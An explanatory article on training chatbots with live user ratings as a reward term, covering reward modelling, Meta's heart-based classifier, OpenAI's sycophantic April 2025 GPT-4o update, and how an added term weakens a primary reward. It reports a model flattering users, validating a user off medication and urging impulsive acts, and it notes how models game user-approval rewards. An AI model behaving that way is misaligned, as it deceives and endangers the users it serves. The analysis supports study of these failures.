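# Using live user thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward term, and how this can weaken the primary reward signal

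## How does a thumbs-up become part of a model's reward?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Meta AI let people rate a response with a thumbs-up, thumbs-down or heart. Developers use these ratings to find faults and compare versions of a model, and can also turn them into a reward, a number that training pushes the model to raise. This practice drew wide attention in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made ChatGPT markedly sycophantic, meaning that it tended to seek approval through flattery and agreement at the expense of truth or the user's interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists a new reward based on thumbs ratings among the probable contributors.

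### From text prediction to reinforcement learning

In pretraining, developers adjust a large language model's internal weights to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. The resulting model can continue almost any document but doesn't reliably answer questions, so developers use post-training to turn it into an assistant. For ChatGPT, OpenAI first does supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good responses written by people or by existing models. Reinforcement learning follows, and it doesn't require example responses. The model writes responses to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and the training algorithm makes the higher-rated ones more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt.

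The score usually has several sources. OpenAI asks whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published rules for model behaviour, and also whether users like them. In the simplest scheme the developer adds the separate scores together, each with its own weight:

R(x, y) = w₁·r₁(x, y) + w₂·r₂(x, y) + …

Here x is the prompt, including the conversation so far, y is the response, each r is a reward term and each w is its weight. The primary reward is the term meant to measure the developer's main standard of quality and conduct.

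Unlike a sum, a good explanation or a kind reply has no ready-made test that a program can run, and people cannot read every response that training produces. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, about 80 contractors supplied the human judgement, while reinforcement learning ran for a million episodes, each producing a new summary that needed a score. OpenAI therefore used a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict what a person would prefer. The contractors compared two summaries of the same post and picked the better one. People paid to do this work under written guidelines are called annotators.

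To turn such choices into scores, developers generally use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers response A to response B:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by three points has a 95% chance. Training adjusts the reward model so that it assigns high probability to the choices people actually made. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so the scores of responses to different prompts share no common scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team could not identify difficult prompts by their low average scores,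 because longer conversations scored systematically lower whatever their difficulty. Selecting prompts by low average score gave role-play and romantic prompts four times their proper share.

A reward model is also only a stand-in for the people whose choices it learned from. OpenAI trained summarisers at different strengths against the same reward model and asked its annotators to judge the output. Past a certain point, further optimisation made the summaries worse. For this reason developers usually add a KL penalty, a charge for moving the policy away from a reference policy, commonly the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. Training then maximises

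average R(x, y) − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x). It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the new policy favours responses that the reference policy rarely gave. The number λ sets how heavily this divergence is penalised. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact solution to this problem, which multiplies the reference probability of each response by e^(R/λ) and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose A scores one point more than B. With λ at 0.5, the solution multiplies A's odds against B by about 7; with λ at 0.1, by about 22,000. So the penalty limits how much the policy changes for a given reward, while the direction of the change depends on the rewards.

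### The path of a single click

An annotator compares two responses, but a user of a live product usually sees only one and either rates it or, far more often, does nothing. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta turned this sparse feedback into a reward for its Meta AI chatbot, using the heart emoji that users can attach to a response.

If a user asks for encouragement before an exam, then presses on the reply and picks the heart, the training record holds up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the response, and the label 1. A response that got no heart has the label 0. Only about one message in a thousand receives a heart, so a classifier trained on the raw data could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting "no heart". Han and colleagues therefore upsampled the positives until they made up 10% of a dataset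 of one million examples. Upsampling inflates the predicted probabilities because hearts are a hundred times more common in the training data than in the product. This matters little if the predictions are only used to rank responses against each other.

The classifier itself started as a small language model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The team replaced the layer that produces text with one that produces a single probability p, and trained it with a loss called binary cross-entropy:

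loss = −[s·log p + (1 − s)·log(1 − p)]

where s is the label, 1 or 0. If the classifier gives a heart a 90% chance and the heart is there, the loss is about 0.1. If the heart is missing, it is 2.3. Confident mistakes therefore cost the most, and training moves p towards the frequency of hearts among similar examples. Han and colleagues tested the result on 5,000 conversations dated later than anything in the training set. Given one response with a heart and one without, the classifier put the right one ahead about 85% of the time.

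During reinforcement learning, the policy, a much larger Llama model, writes four candidate responses to a prompt taken from real traffic. The classifier scores them, and the highest-scoring response becomes the example for the next update. A KL penalty limits drift, and separate reward models cover helpfulness and safety. No user has seen any of the four responses, so the classifier's score is a prediction of whether a user would click the heart. That prediction is based on the features that accompanied hearts in the logs, whether or not those features were the reason users clicked.

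OpenAI has described its own term only as a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Meta's pipeline therefore shows how such a term can work, but it isn't evidence of how ChatGPT's worked.

It is unclear whether single labels can replace comparisons. When a person compares two responses to the same prompt, the reason for their preference must lie in the responses. When a user gives a single response a heart, the cause might be the response, an earlier turn, or the user's good mood. Han and colleagues tested part of this concern with a public set of annotator comparisons. They kept one response from each pair, labelled it 1 or 0, and trained a classifier on these single labels. It predicted preferences only 3% less accurately than a model trained on full pairs. But every label still came from someone who had compared two responses side by side, so the result is stronger evidence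 that the single-label format works than that users' clicks are reliable.

Another weakness is that a 0 does not always mean the user disliked the response. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) models a recorded signal, such as copying a response, as the product of two hidden facts: whether the user liked the response and whether the user was inclined to act on it. The signal is 1 only when both are true, so a satisfied user who simply moves on is recorded as a 0. The inclination to act also varies with the task, since people often copy a factual answer that satisfies them but seldom copy a piece of conversation, even one they enjoyed. A classifier that treats every 0 as disapproval will therefore underrate whole kinds of response that users rarely act on. Thumbs-down clicks do give definite negatives, but they are also scarce.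 *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a nine-week study of the coding assistant Cider Chat, found thumbs of either kind on some 200 of about 36,000 turns, or 0.6%.

### Routes without a reward score

Developers can also skip the reward model and train the policy directly on responses labelled desirable or undesirable, using Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). Ethayarajh and colleagues named the method after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point. KTO treats log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), which measures how much training has raised a response's probability, as an implied reward. The loss pushes this reward above a reference point for desirable responses and below it for undesirable ones. The push weakens when the reward is far from the reference point in either direction, which limits the influence of mislabelled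 data.

In tests on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO, a standard method that learns from paired comparisons. With one small Llama model, it still beat DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the desirable examples. Most of this data again came from annotators' comparisons, but KTO has a clear appeal for a company with a live product. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) chose it for their simulations in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* because providers generally collect thumbs ratings on single responses rather than paired comparisons.

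Ratings can also affect which examples a model is trained on. In rejection sampling, a developer generates several responses to a prompt, scores them, and keeps only the best for fine-tuning. Nie and colleagues built classifiers for a range of user signals but settled on two, which predicted how likely the user was to give a thumbs-up and how likely they were to continue the conversation. They used both to help rank candidates in rejection sampling, but not in the reward for reinforcement learning.

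### What "live" adds

Unlike an annotated dataset, which stays fixed while the policy changes, live feedback changes with the deployed model. Users react to that model's responses, their reactions help train the next model, and the cycle repeats when the next model is deployed. Meta's character chatbots went through 15 versions, the last eight of them in public use. After each release, the team logged and filtered new traffic, sent a sample to annotators, retrained the reward models, trained a new chatbot and compared it with the old one in an A/B test, which randomly assigns live users to different models.

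Developers have good technical reasons to want fresh data. One of Nie and colleagues' reward models, trained on comparisons gathered up to September 2024, predicted annotators' choices with 72.5% accuracy on that month's batch and 57.2% on the next month's, where chance would give 50%. In a separate A/B test, a chatbot trained on prompts from the latest model's traffic drew 10.6% more engagement from active users than one trained on prompts from older versions. Some companies collect data and retrain their models much faster. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, turns interactions with the current model into rewards and can produce a new version every five hours. For its autocomplete model, Cursor reported taking 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step.

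Unlike a fixed dataset, live ratings have the drawback that each version of the model affects the data developers use to train the next, because users can rate only the responses they see. If one round of training makes a model chattier, the next round's ratings will come largely from chatty conversations.

Companies were using user feedback to improve chatbots before the current products existed. Meta put its BlenderBot 3 chatbot on a public website in 2022 and gathered 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, used this data to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x. The share of responses that evaluators called good rose from 85.3% to 94.4%, although about 30% of participants had held adversarial conversations or sent toxic messages. At the start-up Chai Research, Irvine, Boubert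 and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained a reward model to predict whether users would continue, ask for another response or award stars. They used it to pick the best of several responses during each conversation, without changing the chatbot's weights. Conversations grew up to 70% longer, and user retention rose by more than 30%.

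Chai's signals mix deliberate ratings with user behaviour, and the two are worth distinguishing. A thumb, heart or star rating is a deliberate verdict on a response, whereas a developer has to infer a verdict when a user keeps chatting, comes back the next day or presses "regenerate". Papers differ on which signals they call explicit and which implicit. *Reading Between the Lines* treats thumbs as explicit feedback and the mood of a user's later messages as implicit. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) also reserves "implicit" for feedback found in the conversation itself. Han and colleagues call heart reactions implicit, and Wang and colleagues class ratings as explicit but "liking" as implicit.

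### The case for user ratings

For most developers, the main reason to use live ratings is cost. Annotators must be recruited, trained and paid, whereas users rate responses for free. Even if users leave only one heart per thousand messages, a product with millions of users collects more labels than most annotation budgets could buy. Williams and colleagues, who criticize the practice, add that satisfied users are good for business and that individual feedback could let a model adapt to each person's needs.

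The better argument for user ratings is that users judge their own conversations, while annotators apply researchers' guidelines to conversations in which they have no stake. Han and colleagues contend that real users have goals, circumstances and values that such guidelines often miss. Xu and colleagues similarly point out that crowdworkers paid to chat may talk about different things from people who chose to chat. A user who asked for help with a letter to a landlord knows whether the draft fits the situation, whereas an annotator has to guess. Annotators' labels are also quite noisy. When Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge the same pairs for how engaging they were, their standard reward models agreed with a randomly chosen annotator about 60% of the time, and reached 71% only on pairs where all three annotators agreed.

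Thumbs ratings carry information about quality. OpenAI defends its thumbs signal as often useful, since "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong", and the BlenderBot data give this some support. Crowdworkers who reviewed the messages found fault with 17.5% of those that users had left unrated and, based on the sampled rates, about half of those that users had rated thumbs-down. A thumbs-up was less informative, as crowdworkers still found fault with 10% of the liked messages. Where user and crowdworker disagreed, either could have been right. Meta's character team made annotators' preferences the primary reward and user signals an auxiliary one, reasoning that a developer can control the quality of annotations, while user data stayed noisy even after extensive filtering.

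## What happened with the GPT-4o update of April 2025?

Like Meta's character team, OpenAI trained its chatbot on a primary reward. In the spring of 2025, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings when training GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI had launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and within a year had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. For each update, staff often tested many small changes to the training process separately, then combined them in one model and evaluated it before launch.

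The fullest account of how OpenAI chose the April version is the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. According to the article, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o from slightly different training recipes. OpenAI kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, then A/B tested these on some of its users. Four employees said that users preferred the responses of one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

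Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told reporters that OpenAI began tracking how often people used the product in early 2023, despite objections from colleagues who saw no reason to care. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure of success. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether return rates were ever part of the reward, but they did help decide which model the company released. When a company trains several candidate models and releases the one users like best, it favours pleasing behaviour, in addition to any effect the reward had during training.

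### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The company expected users to find the change fairly subtle, so it did not announce it in advance and published few details in its release notes. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality".

Users began complaining almost immediately and posted ChatGPT replies that they found absurd. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". Another described a version of the trolley problem in which they had saved a toaster at the expense of three cows and two cats. Tangermann reports in *OpenAI Says It's Identified Why ChatGPT Became a Groveling Sycophant* that ChatGPT told this user the choice was not "wrong" but "just revealing".

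Other replies were dangerous. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT said it was proud of the user for "speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully". OpenAI later acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Users posted these replies because they were striking, and OpenAI never published how often the model behaved this way, so the examples show what kind of failure occurred but not how common it was.

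OpenAI watched usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives with each conversation, because this was the quickest way to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours, while staff worked out what had gone wrong. OpenAI published a short explanation on Tuesday 29 April and a longer one on Friday 2 May.

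### OpenAI's diagnosis

In its first explanation, a brief post titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. As a result, it said, the model had drifted towards responses that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI mentioned thumbs ratings only as one of the signals it routinely used to teach models how to apply its principles.

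By 2 May OpenAI had given a more specific account. The update had combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Memory lets ChatGPT carry details about a user from one conversation into later ones; OpenAI did not explain what "fresher data" covered. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI now thought that each might have helped push the model towards sycophancy once they were combined. OpenAI gave the example of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which the update had added as an extra reward signal.

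OpenAI believed that "in aggregate" the changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Adding a new reward can weaken the influence of an old one even if the old one's weight stays the same, because training responds to their total. OpenAI added that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable responses and had "likely" amplified the shift. It had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

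OpenAI blamed the weakening of its primary reward signal on all of the changes together and said the thumbs reward in particular had likely amplified the effect. Many retellings simplify this. Georgetown Law writes that OpenAI "applied heavier weights on user satisfaction metrics", but OpenAI had described a new signal and disclosed no weights. The Innovation Attorney writes in *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation* that OpenAI blamed a reward built from aggregated user approval for weakening the model's "primary accuracy controls". But OpenAI used "in aggregate" to describe the changes, not the ratings, and did not say that its primary reward measured accuracy.

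The Times account also puts more of the blame on users' approval than OpenAI did in public. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the teams examining HH found the "culprit" was the excessive weight they had given in training to exchanges that users liked. This could mean that the thumbs reward had too large a weight, or equally that popular conversations made up too much of the training data, a different mechanism that would need a different remedy. The reporters give no figures that would distinguish the two.

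### What the diagnosis leaves open

OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment". The explanation is plausible and came from the people with access to the training runs, but OpenAI published nothing that would let anyone else check it. The company did not disclose the weights of the reward terms, describe the primary reward, or report an ablation, in which researchers remove one change and retrain the model to see what difference it makes.

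Even a simple ablation might not have settled how much of the problem the thumbs reward caused. Suppose sycophancy rose only when the thumbs reward and the fresher data were both present. Removing either one would then eliminate the whole increase, so each would look fully responsible. To separate the effects of three changes, OpenAI would have to train a model for each of the eight combinations and measure its sycophancy. The update contained more than three changes, so the full experiment would require even more models.

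OpenAI's statement that each change "had looked beneficial individually" also doesn't show that each was harmless, because its launch process had no sycophancy evaluation. A change could have made the model somewhat more sycophantic and still have looked like an improvement. The changes may have been harmless separately and harmful together, or several may each have added a little sycophancy that nobody noticed until the combined effect was large. OpenAI's posts are consistent with both possibilities.

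The system prompt may also have contributed. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, as saying that the update "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects". Some of the behaviour that users saw in the first three days may therefore have had nothing to do with any reward. In its longer post, OpenAI mentioned the prompt only as part of the remedy. The Sunday-night change to the prompt doesn't show whether training or the original prompt caused the behaviour, because a better prompt can suppress a fault from either. Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, blamed the handling of feedback, saying that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance".

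There is also evidence that GPT-4o was sycophantic before HH. Altman conceded on X that the company's most recent updates, not just HH, had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included the late March version, which OpenAI called GG internally. If OpenAI introduced the thumbs reward in the April update, as it said, that reward cannot explain GG's behaviour. Ratings might have influenced GG in some other way, since OpenAI said on 29 April that it routinely used them in training. But the primary reward was evidently only partly limiting sycophancy even before OpenAI added the new term.

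Some critics cared less about exactly how much the ratings were to blame than about the decision to train on them at all. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, welcomed the longer post but called any use of thumbs-up data risky, because he doubted that anyone understood all the ways it could go wrong. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, argued that a model that games a reward for solving mathematics problems produces bad answers, whereas one that games a user metric does so by influencing the user's mind. This is a serious argument about what such a reward encourages, but it isn't evidence of how much the thumbs term contributed in April.

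### Why the review let it through

OpenAI reviewed new versions of GPT-4o by running them on fixed sets of test questions, having experts talk to them, carrying out safety evaluations and holding small A/B tests. HH did well on the fixed tests, which covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. None of the evaluations used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, explicitly required them to avoid it. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that work part of the launch process. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

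OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly focused on direct harm by a malicious user. A sycophantic model puts the user at risk, and that user often has no bad intentions. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (invented facts) and deception, but it used these results mainly to track progress, not to block a release.

The A/B tests had a different weakness. OpenAI judged them by thumbs ratings, which it had just trained the model to improve, as well as by side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would probably do well on these tests, so the good result was weak evidence that the update had improved the model in any other respect. OpenAI later admitted that the tests lacked the right signals to reveal sycophancy in enough detail.

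OpenAI said that some expert testers had found that the model "felt" slightly off, but that they had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The Times account by Hill and Valentino-DeVries suggests a clearer warning. It reports that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

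The accounts can be reconciled if the Slack discussion never became a formal test result, but they give different impressions of how much OpenAI knew. OpenAI describes a choice between good test results and a vague unease among some of its testers, while the employees say the specialists had already identified the fault by name. In both accounts, OpenAI overruled the specialist testers because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". It promised to treat problems with model behaviour as grounds for blocking future launches, even when A/B tests looked good.

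Georgetown Law describes the decision as part of a longer history of cuts to OpenAI's safety work. OpenAI had dissolved a safety team in May 2024, and two weeks before the April update the Financial Times reported that the company had sharply reduced the time and resources for safety testing. These cuts might help explain why OpenAI had no sycophancy test, but Georgetown Law offers no direct evidence of a connection. It also lists questions that OpenAI did not answer in its posts, including who authorised the release and what threshold a model had to meet.

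### The restored model and its retirement

OpenAI restored GG, a version that Altman himself had considered too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep the March update's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback removed the April changes, including the thumbs reward, but returned hundreds of millions of people to a model that was still sycophantic, though less so. Neither of OpenAI's posts makes clear whether the company kept a thumbs reward in later training. On 29 April it said only that it was revising its use of feedback to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

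The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases illustrate the harm that may result when a chatbot validates whatever a troubled user believes. They are weak evidence about the effect of the thumbs reward, because HH was in general use for only a few days and the cases cover a much longer period.

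In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Some users complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend. The commercial pressure that had favoured HH continued. In October Turley told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users and linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% rise in daily active users by the end of the year.

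GPT-4o remained available for some time. Ground News' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* carried a report that outside developers would lose access to the chatgpt-4o-latest version on 16 February 2026. The Innovation Attorney confirms that OpenAI retired several GPT-4o models that month.

### What the court cases have added

Sycophancy has since become a standard allegation in lawsuits against OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. The eight states cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company set out to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Private plaintiffs have also brought more than a dozen cases in California, where the courts have consolidated many of them into one coordinated proceeding.

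The complaints have so far relied on what was already public about the reward. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that GPT-4o was "engineered" to flatter and validate users, and quotes OpenAI's post of 29 April as an admission. But the complaint is mainly about conversations in March 2025, in which GPT-4o allegedly reinforced a man's religious delusions before he attempted suicide late that month. OpenAI released HH about four weeks later. If the allegations are accurate, they are further evidence that GPT-4o could be dangerously sycophantic before the April update, and OpenAI's explanation of that update cannot account for the earlier behavior.

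The Florida Attorney General likewise calls sycophancy a design feature, meant to draw users into ever deeper conversations. One piece of evidence is a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". This ratio is hard to interpret without knowing how often "yes" was the right answer. It also describes ChatGPT in general, so it cannot isolate the effect of one update or reward.

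OpenAI had already identified sycophancy as a behaviour to avoid, so the public record does not fit the claim of deliberate design very well. It does not support pure accident either, because the company released HH after its own specialists had objected to it. Internal records could clarify what the company intended and what part the thumbs reward played, and state investigators have asked for some of them. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena on 12 June 2026 that covered model sycophancy and user retention. OpenAI said it would respond "constructively", as Condon reports in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026).

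## How can a new reward term weaken one whose weight nobody changed?

OpenAI said that its April changes had weakened the primary reward but did not explain how. A new term can weaken the primary reward by cancelling it, shrinking its share of the total, outweighing it when the algorithm rescales the scores, or using up training that would otherwise have raised it.

### The policy that training aims for

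In a hypothetical example, a user asks a chatbot about a weak business plan, and the chatbot can either flatter the user or answer candidly. The base policy (the model before reinforcement learning) flatters 20% of the time and answers candidly 80% of the time. The primary reward is 1 for the candid answer and 0 for the flattering one. The user-feedback term, which predicts a thumbs-up, gives the opposite scores.

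The reweighting rule described earlier follows from the objective that training maximises. Write β for 1/λ, so that a larger β means a weaker KL penalty and a stronger push towards high scores. If the total reward is R(y) = Σ wᵢ·rᵢ(y), the objective is

average R(y) − (1/β) · KL(p ‖ p_base)

where the average is over the responses of the policy p. Since R(y) equals (1/β)·log e^(β·R(y)), the reward can go inside the logarithm of the divergence, and the whole expression becomes

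−(1/β) · average of log [ p(y) / (p_base(y) · e^(β·R(y))) ]

Dividing the denominator by its total, Z, turns it into a probability distribution, p*. The expression then equals −(1/β)·KL(p ‖ p*) plus a constant. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions agree, so the best policy is p* itself:

p*(y) = p_base(y) · exp(β · Σ wᵢ·rᵢ(y)) / Z

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) bases its analysis on the same formula for a single reward. It treats the formula as an idealisation because real training runs, with finite data and computing power, only approximate it.

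With two answers, Z cancels out of the odds:

odds of flattery = base odds × exp(β · Σ wᵢ·[rᵢ(flattering) − rᵢ(candid)])

The base odds of flattery are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. With β = 2 and only the primary reward, at weight 1, training multiplies these odds by e⁻², about 0.135, which lowers the probability of flattery from 20% to 3.3%.

### Opposition

The developer then adds the user term and leaves the primary reward's weight at 1. With a user weight of 0.5, flattery rises from 3.3% to 8.4%. With a weight of 1, the two terms cancel and flattery is 20%, the same as before reinforcement learning. With a weight of 1.5, it reaches 40%.

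In all three cases the primary reward still multiplies the odds of flattery by 0.135. Under pure opposition, then, its effect on the odds is as strong as before, but the user reward now counteracts it. Its effect on the rate of flattery is even larger than before. Removing the primary reward when the user weight is 1 would raise flattery from 20% to 65%, while removing it from the original setup would have raised flattery only from 3.3% to 20%.

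The balance between the weights also determines whether further optimisation reduces or increases flattery. If the developer doubles β to 4, flattery falls from 8.4% to 3.3% with a user weight of 0.5, but rises from 40% to 65% with a weight of 1.5. Near the tipping point, a small change in weight can reverse the effect of more training. Meta has tested this kind of trade-off by training its chatbot with different weights on predicted hearts, as a later section describes.

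No answer in the example scores well on both terms, but a real model might find one that is both candid and kind. Suppose the base policy gives such an answer 5% of the time, replacing some of its plainly candid answers, and that it earns 1 from both terms. With equal weights, training raises its share to 28%, and flattery ends at 15% instead of 20%. This is still far above the 3.3% that results from training on the primary term alone.

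Image generators offer a loose analogy for both outcomes. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports on an image model trained only on a reward learned from people's preferences. Its score on that reward rose by 33%, while its faithfulness to the user's prompt fell by about 14%. A different model was trained on a preference reward and a faithfulness reward together. Its faithfulness rose by 10.5% and its preference score by 3.5%, so the two aims were compatible for that model. Training the same model on the faithfulness reward alone raised faithfulness by less.

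### Dilution

The user-rating term can do harm even if it doesn't favour flattery. *DVAO* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way of combining rewards as a weighted average, with weights that sum to one. Under that convention, any new term takes weight from the old ones. A developer who starts with one reward and adds a second, equally weighted one halves the weight of the first, perhaps without thinking of this as a change to that reward.

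In the example, suppose the primary and user terms each get a weight of 0.5, and the user term scores both answers the same. Flattery still rises from 3.3% to 8.4%. With four such neutral terms and all five weights equal, it rises to 14%. If a single user term opposes the primary and each has a weight of 0.5, flattery returns to 20%, so opposition and dilution can act together. A user term that agreed with the primary would do no harm, because the candid answer would still lead by one point.

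Dilution depends on the KL penalty. Halving every reward has the same effect as doubling λ, since the penalty then counts twice as much relative to the rewards. The developer could undo dilution from a neutral term by halving λ, but changing λ would not undo opposition. If the two terms cancel exactly, flattery stays at 20% for every value of λ.

### When the algorithm rescales the total

Some algorithms change the strength of the primary reward even when the developer leaves every weight alone. An important example is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses, often between 4 and 16. The algorithm adds up each response's rewards and compares the total with the rest of the group:

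advantage = (R − group mean of R) / (group standard deviation of R)

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Comparing responses within a group means the developer doesn't have to train a second network to estimate the expected reward for a prompt.

A new term can weaken an old one because the advantage is divided by the standard deviation of the group's total rewards. Suppose the primary scores in a group have a standard deviation of 1. With no other reward, a response that beats the average by one point has an advantage of 1. If we add a user term whose scores are independent of the primary scores and have a standard deviation of 2, the variances add, so the total has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5 and a standard deviation of √5. The same one-point lead on the primary now gives an average advantage of 1/√5, or about 0.45.

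In *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025), a theorem covers the general case. For large groups, the correlation between one reward and the advantage is

Corr(rᵢ, advantage) = (σᵢ² + Σ Cov(rᵢ, rⱼ)) / (σ·σᵢ)

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of reward i, σ is that of the total, and the sum runs over all the other rewards. If the rewards are unrelated, the correlation is σᵢ/σ, which again gives 1/√5 for the primary. Rewards that conflict have a negative covariance, which lowers the correlation further.

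Some developers use a variant of GRPO that leaves out the division. The correlation stays at 1/√5 because any single update is still mostly noise, but a one-point lead on the primary reward keeps its full value, and the noise averages out over many updates. With the division, the primary's average effect on the updates shrinks. GRPO usually applies the KL penalty separately, so the penalty stays at full strength when the primary weakens. If the primary's effective weight in the running example fell from 1 to 0.45, flattery would settle at about 9%.

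A reward term's influence depends on its weight multiplied by the spread of its scores, so the weight alone can be misleading. The probability that a user will click a heart lies between 0 and 1, while a reward model trained on comparisons can produce scores several points apart, so giving both terms a weight of 1 doesn't necessarily give them equal influence.

Ichihara and colleagues found that high-variance rewards can dominate training. In a simple simulation with three rewards, whose random variation had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1, GRPO learned the two less variable rewards slowly or not at all. The researchers also trained small language models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another, which varied more, for readability. In a Llama model, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In some cases the model avoided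 difficult Japanese by answering in English, which did not lower the readability score. A separate AI judge preferred the trained model to the original only 36% of the time. Another model also lost accuracy under GRPO, but the judge preferred its translations to the original's 66% of the time, so the dominance of one reward doesn't always make the result worse overall.

### Normalising each reward separately

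One response is to rescale each reward by its own spread before adding them, as Ichihara and colleagues proposed. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a similar method that also rescales the combined result across the whole training batch.

The GDPO paper focuses mainly on lost information. Suppose each response in a group of two is scored on two pass-or-fail rewards. If one response fails both tests and the other passes one, GRPO assigns advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. It assigns the same advantages if the better response passes both. GDPO doubles them to −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case, so passing both tests is reinforced more strongly than passing one.

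The results so far conflict. The table gives accuracy before training, after GRPO on the summed rewards, and after GDPO. The second reward was for short answers on the mathematics tasks and for correct formatting on the tool-use tasks. AIME is a hard mathematics competition, and the other mathematics rows average five benchmarks.

| Study | Task and model size | Before | Summed | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
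| Liu and colleagues | AIME, 1.5 billion parameters | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| Liu and colleagues | Tool use, 1.5 billion | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Mathematics, 4 billion | 25.8% | 39.0% | 13.4% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Mathematics, 8 billion | 33.3% | 46.3% | 14.7% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Tool use, 3 billion | 36.1% | 51.0% | 52.7% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Tool use, 7 billion | 47.8% | 58.4% | 60.1% |

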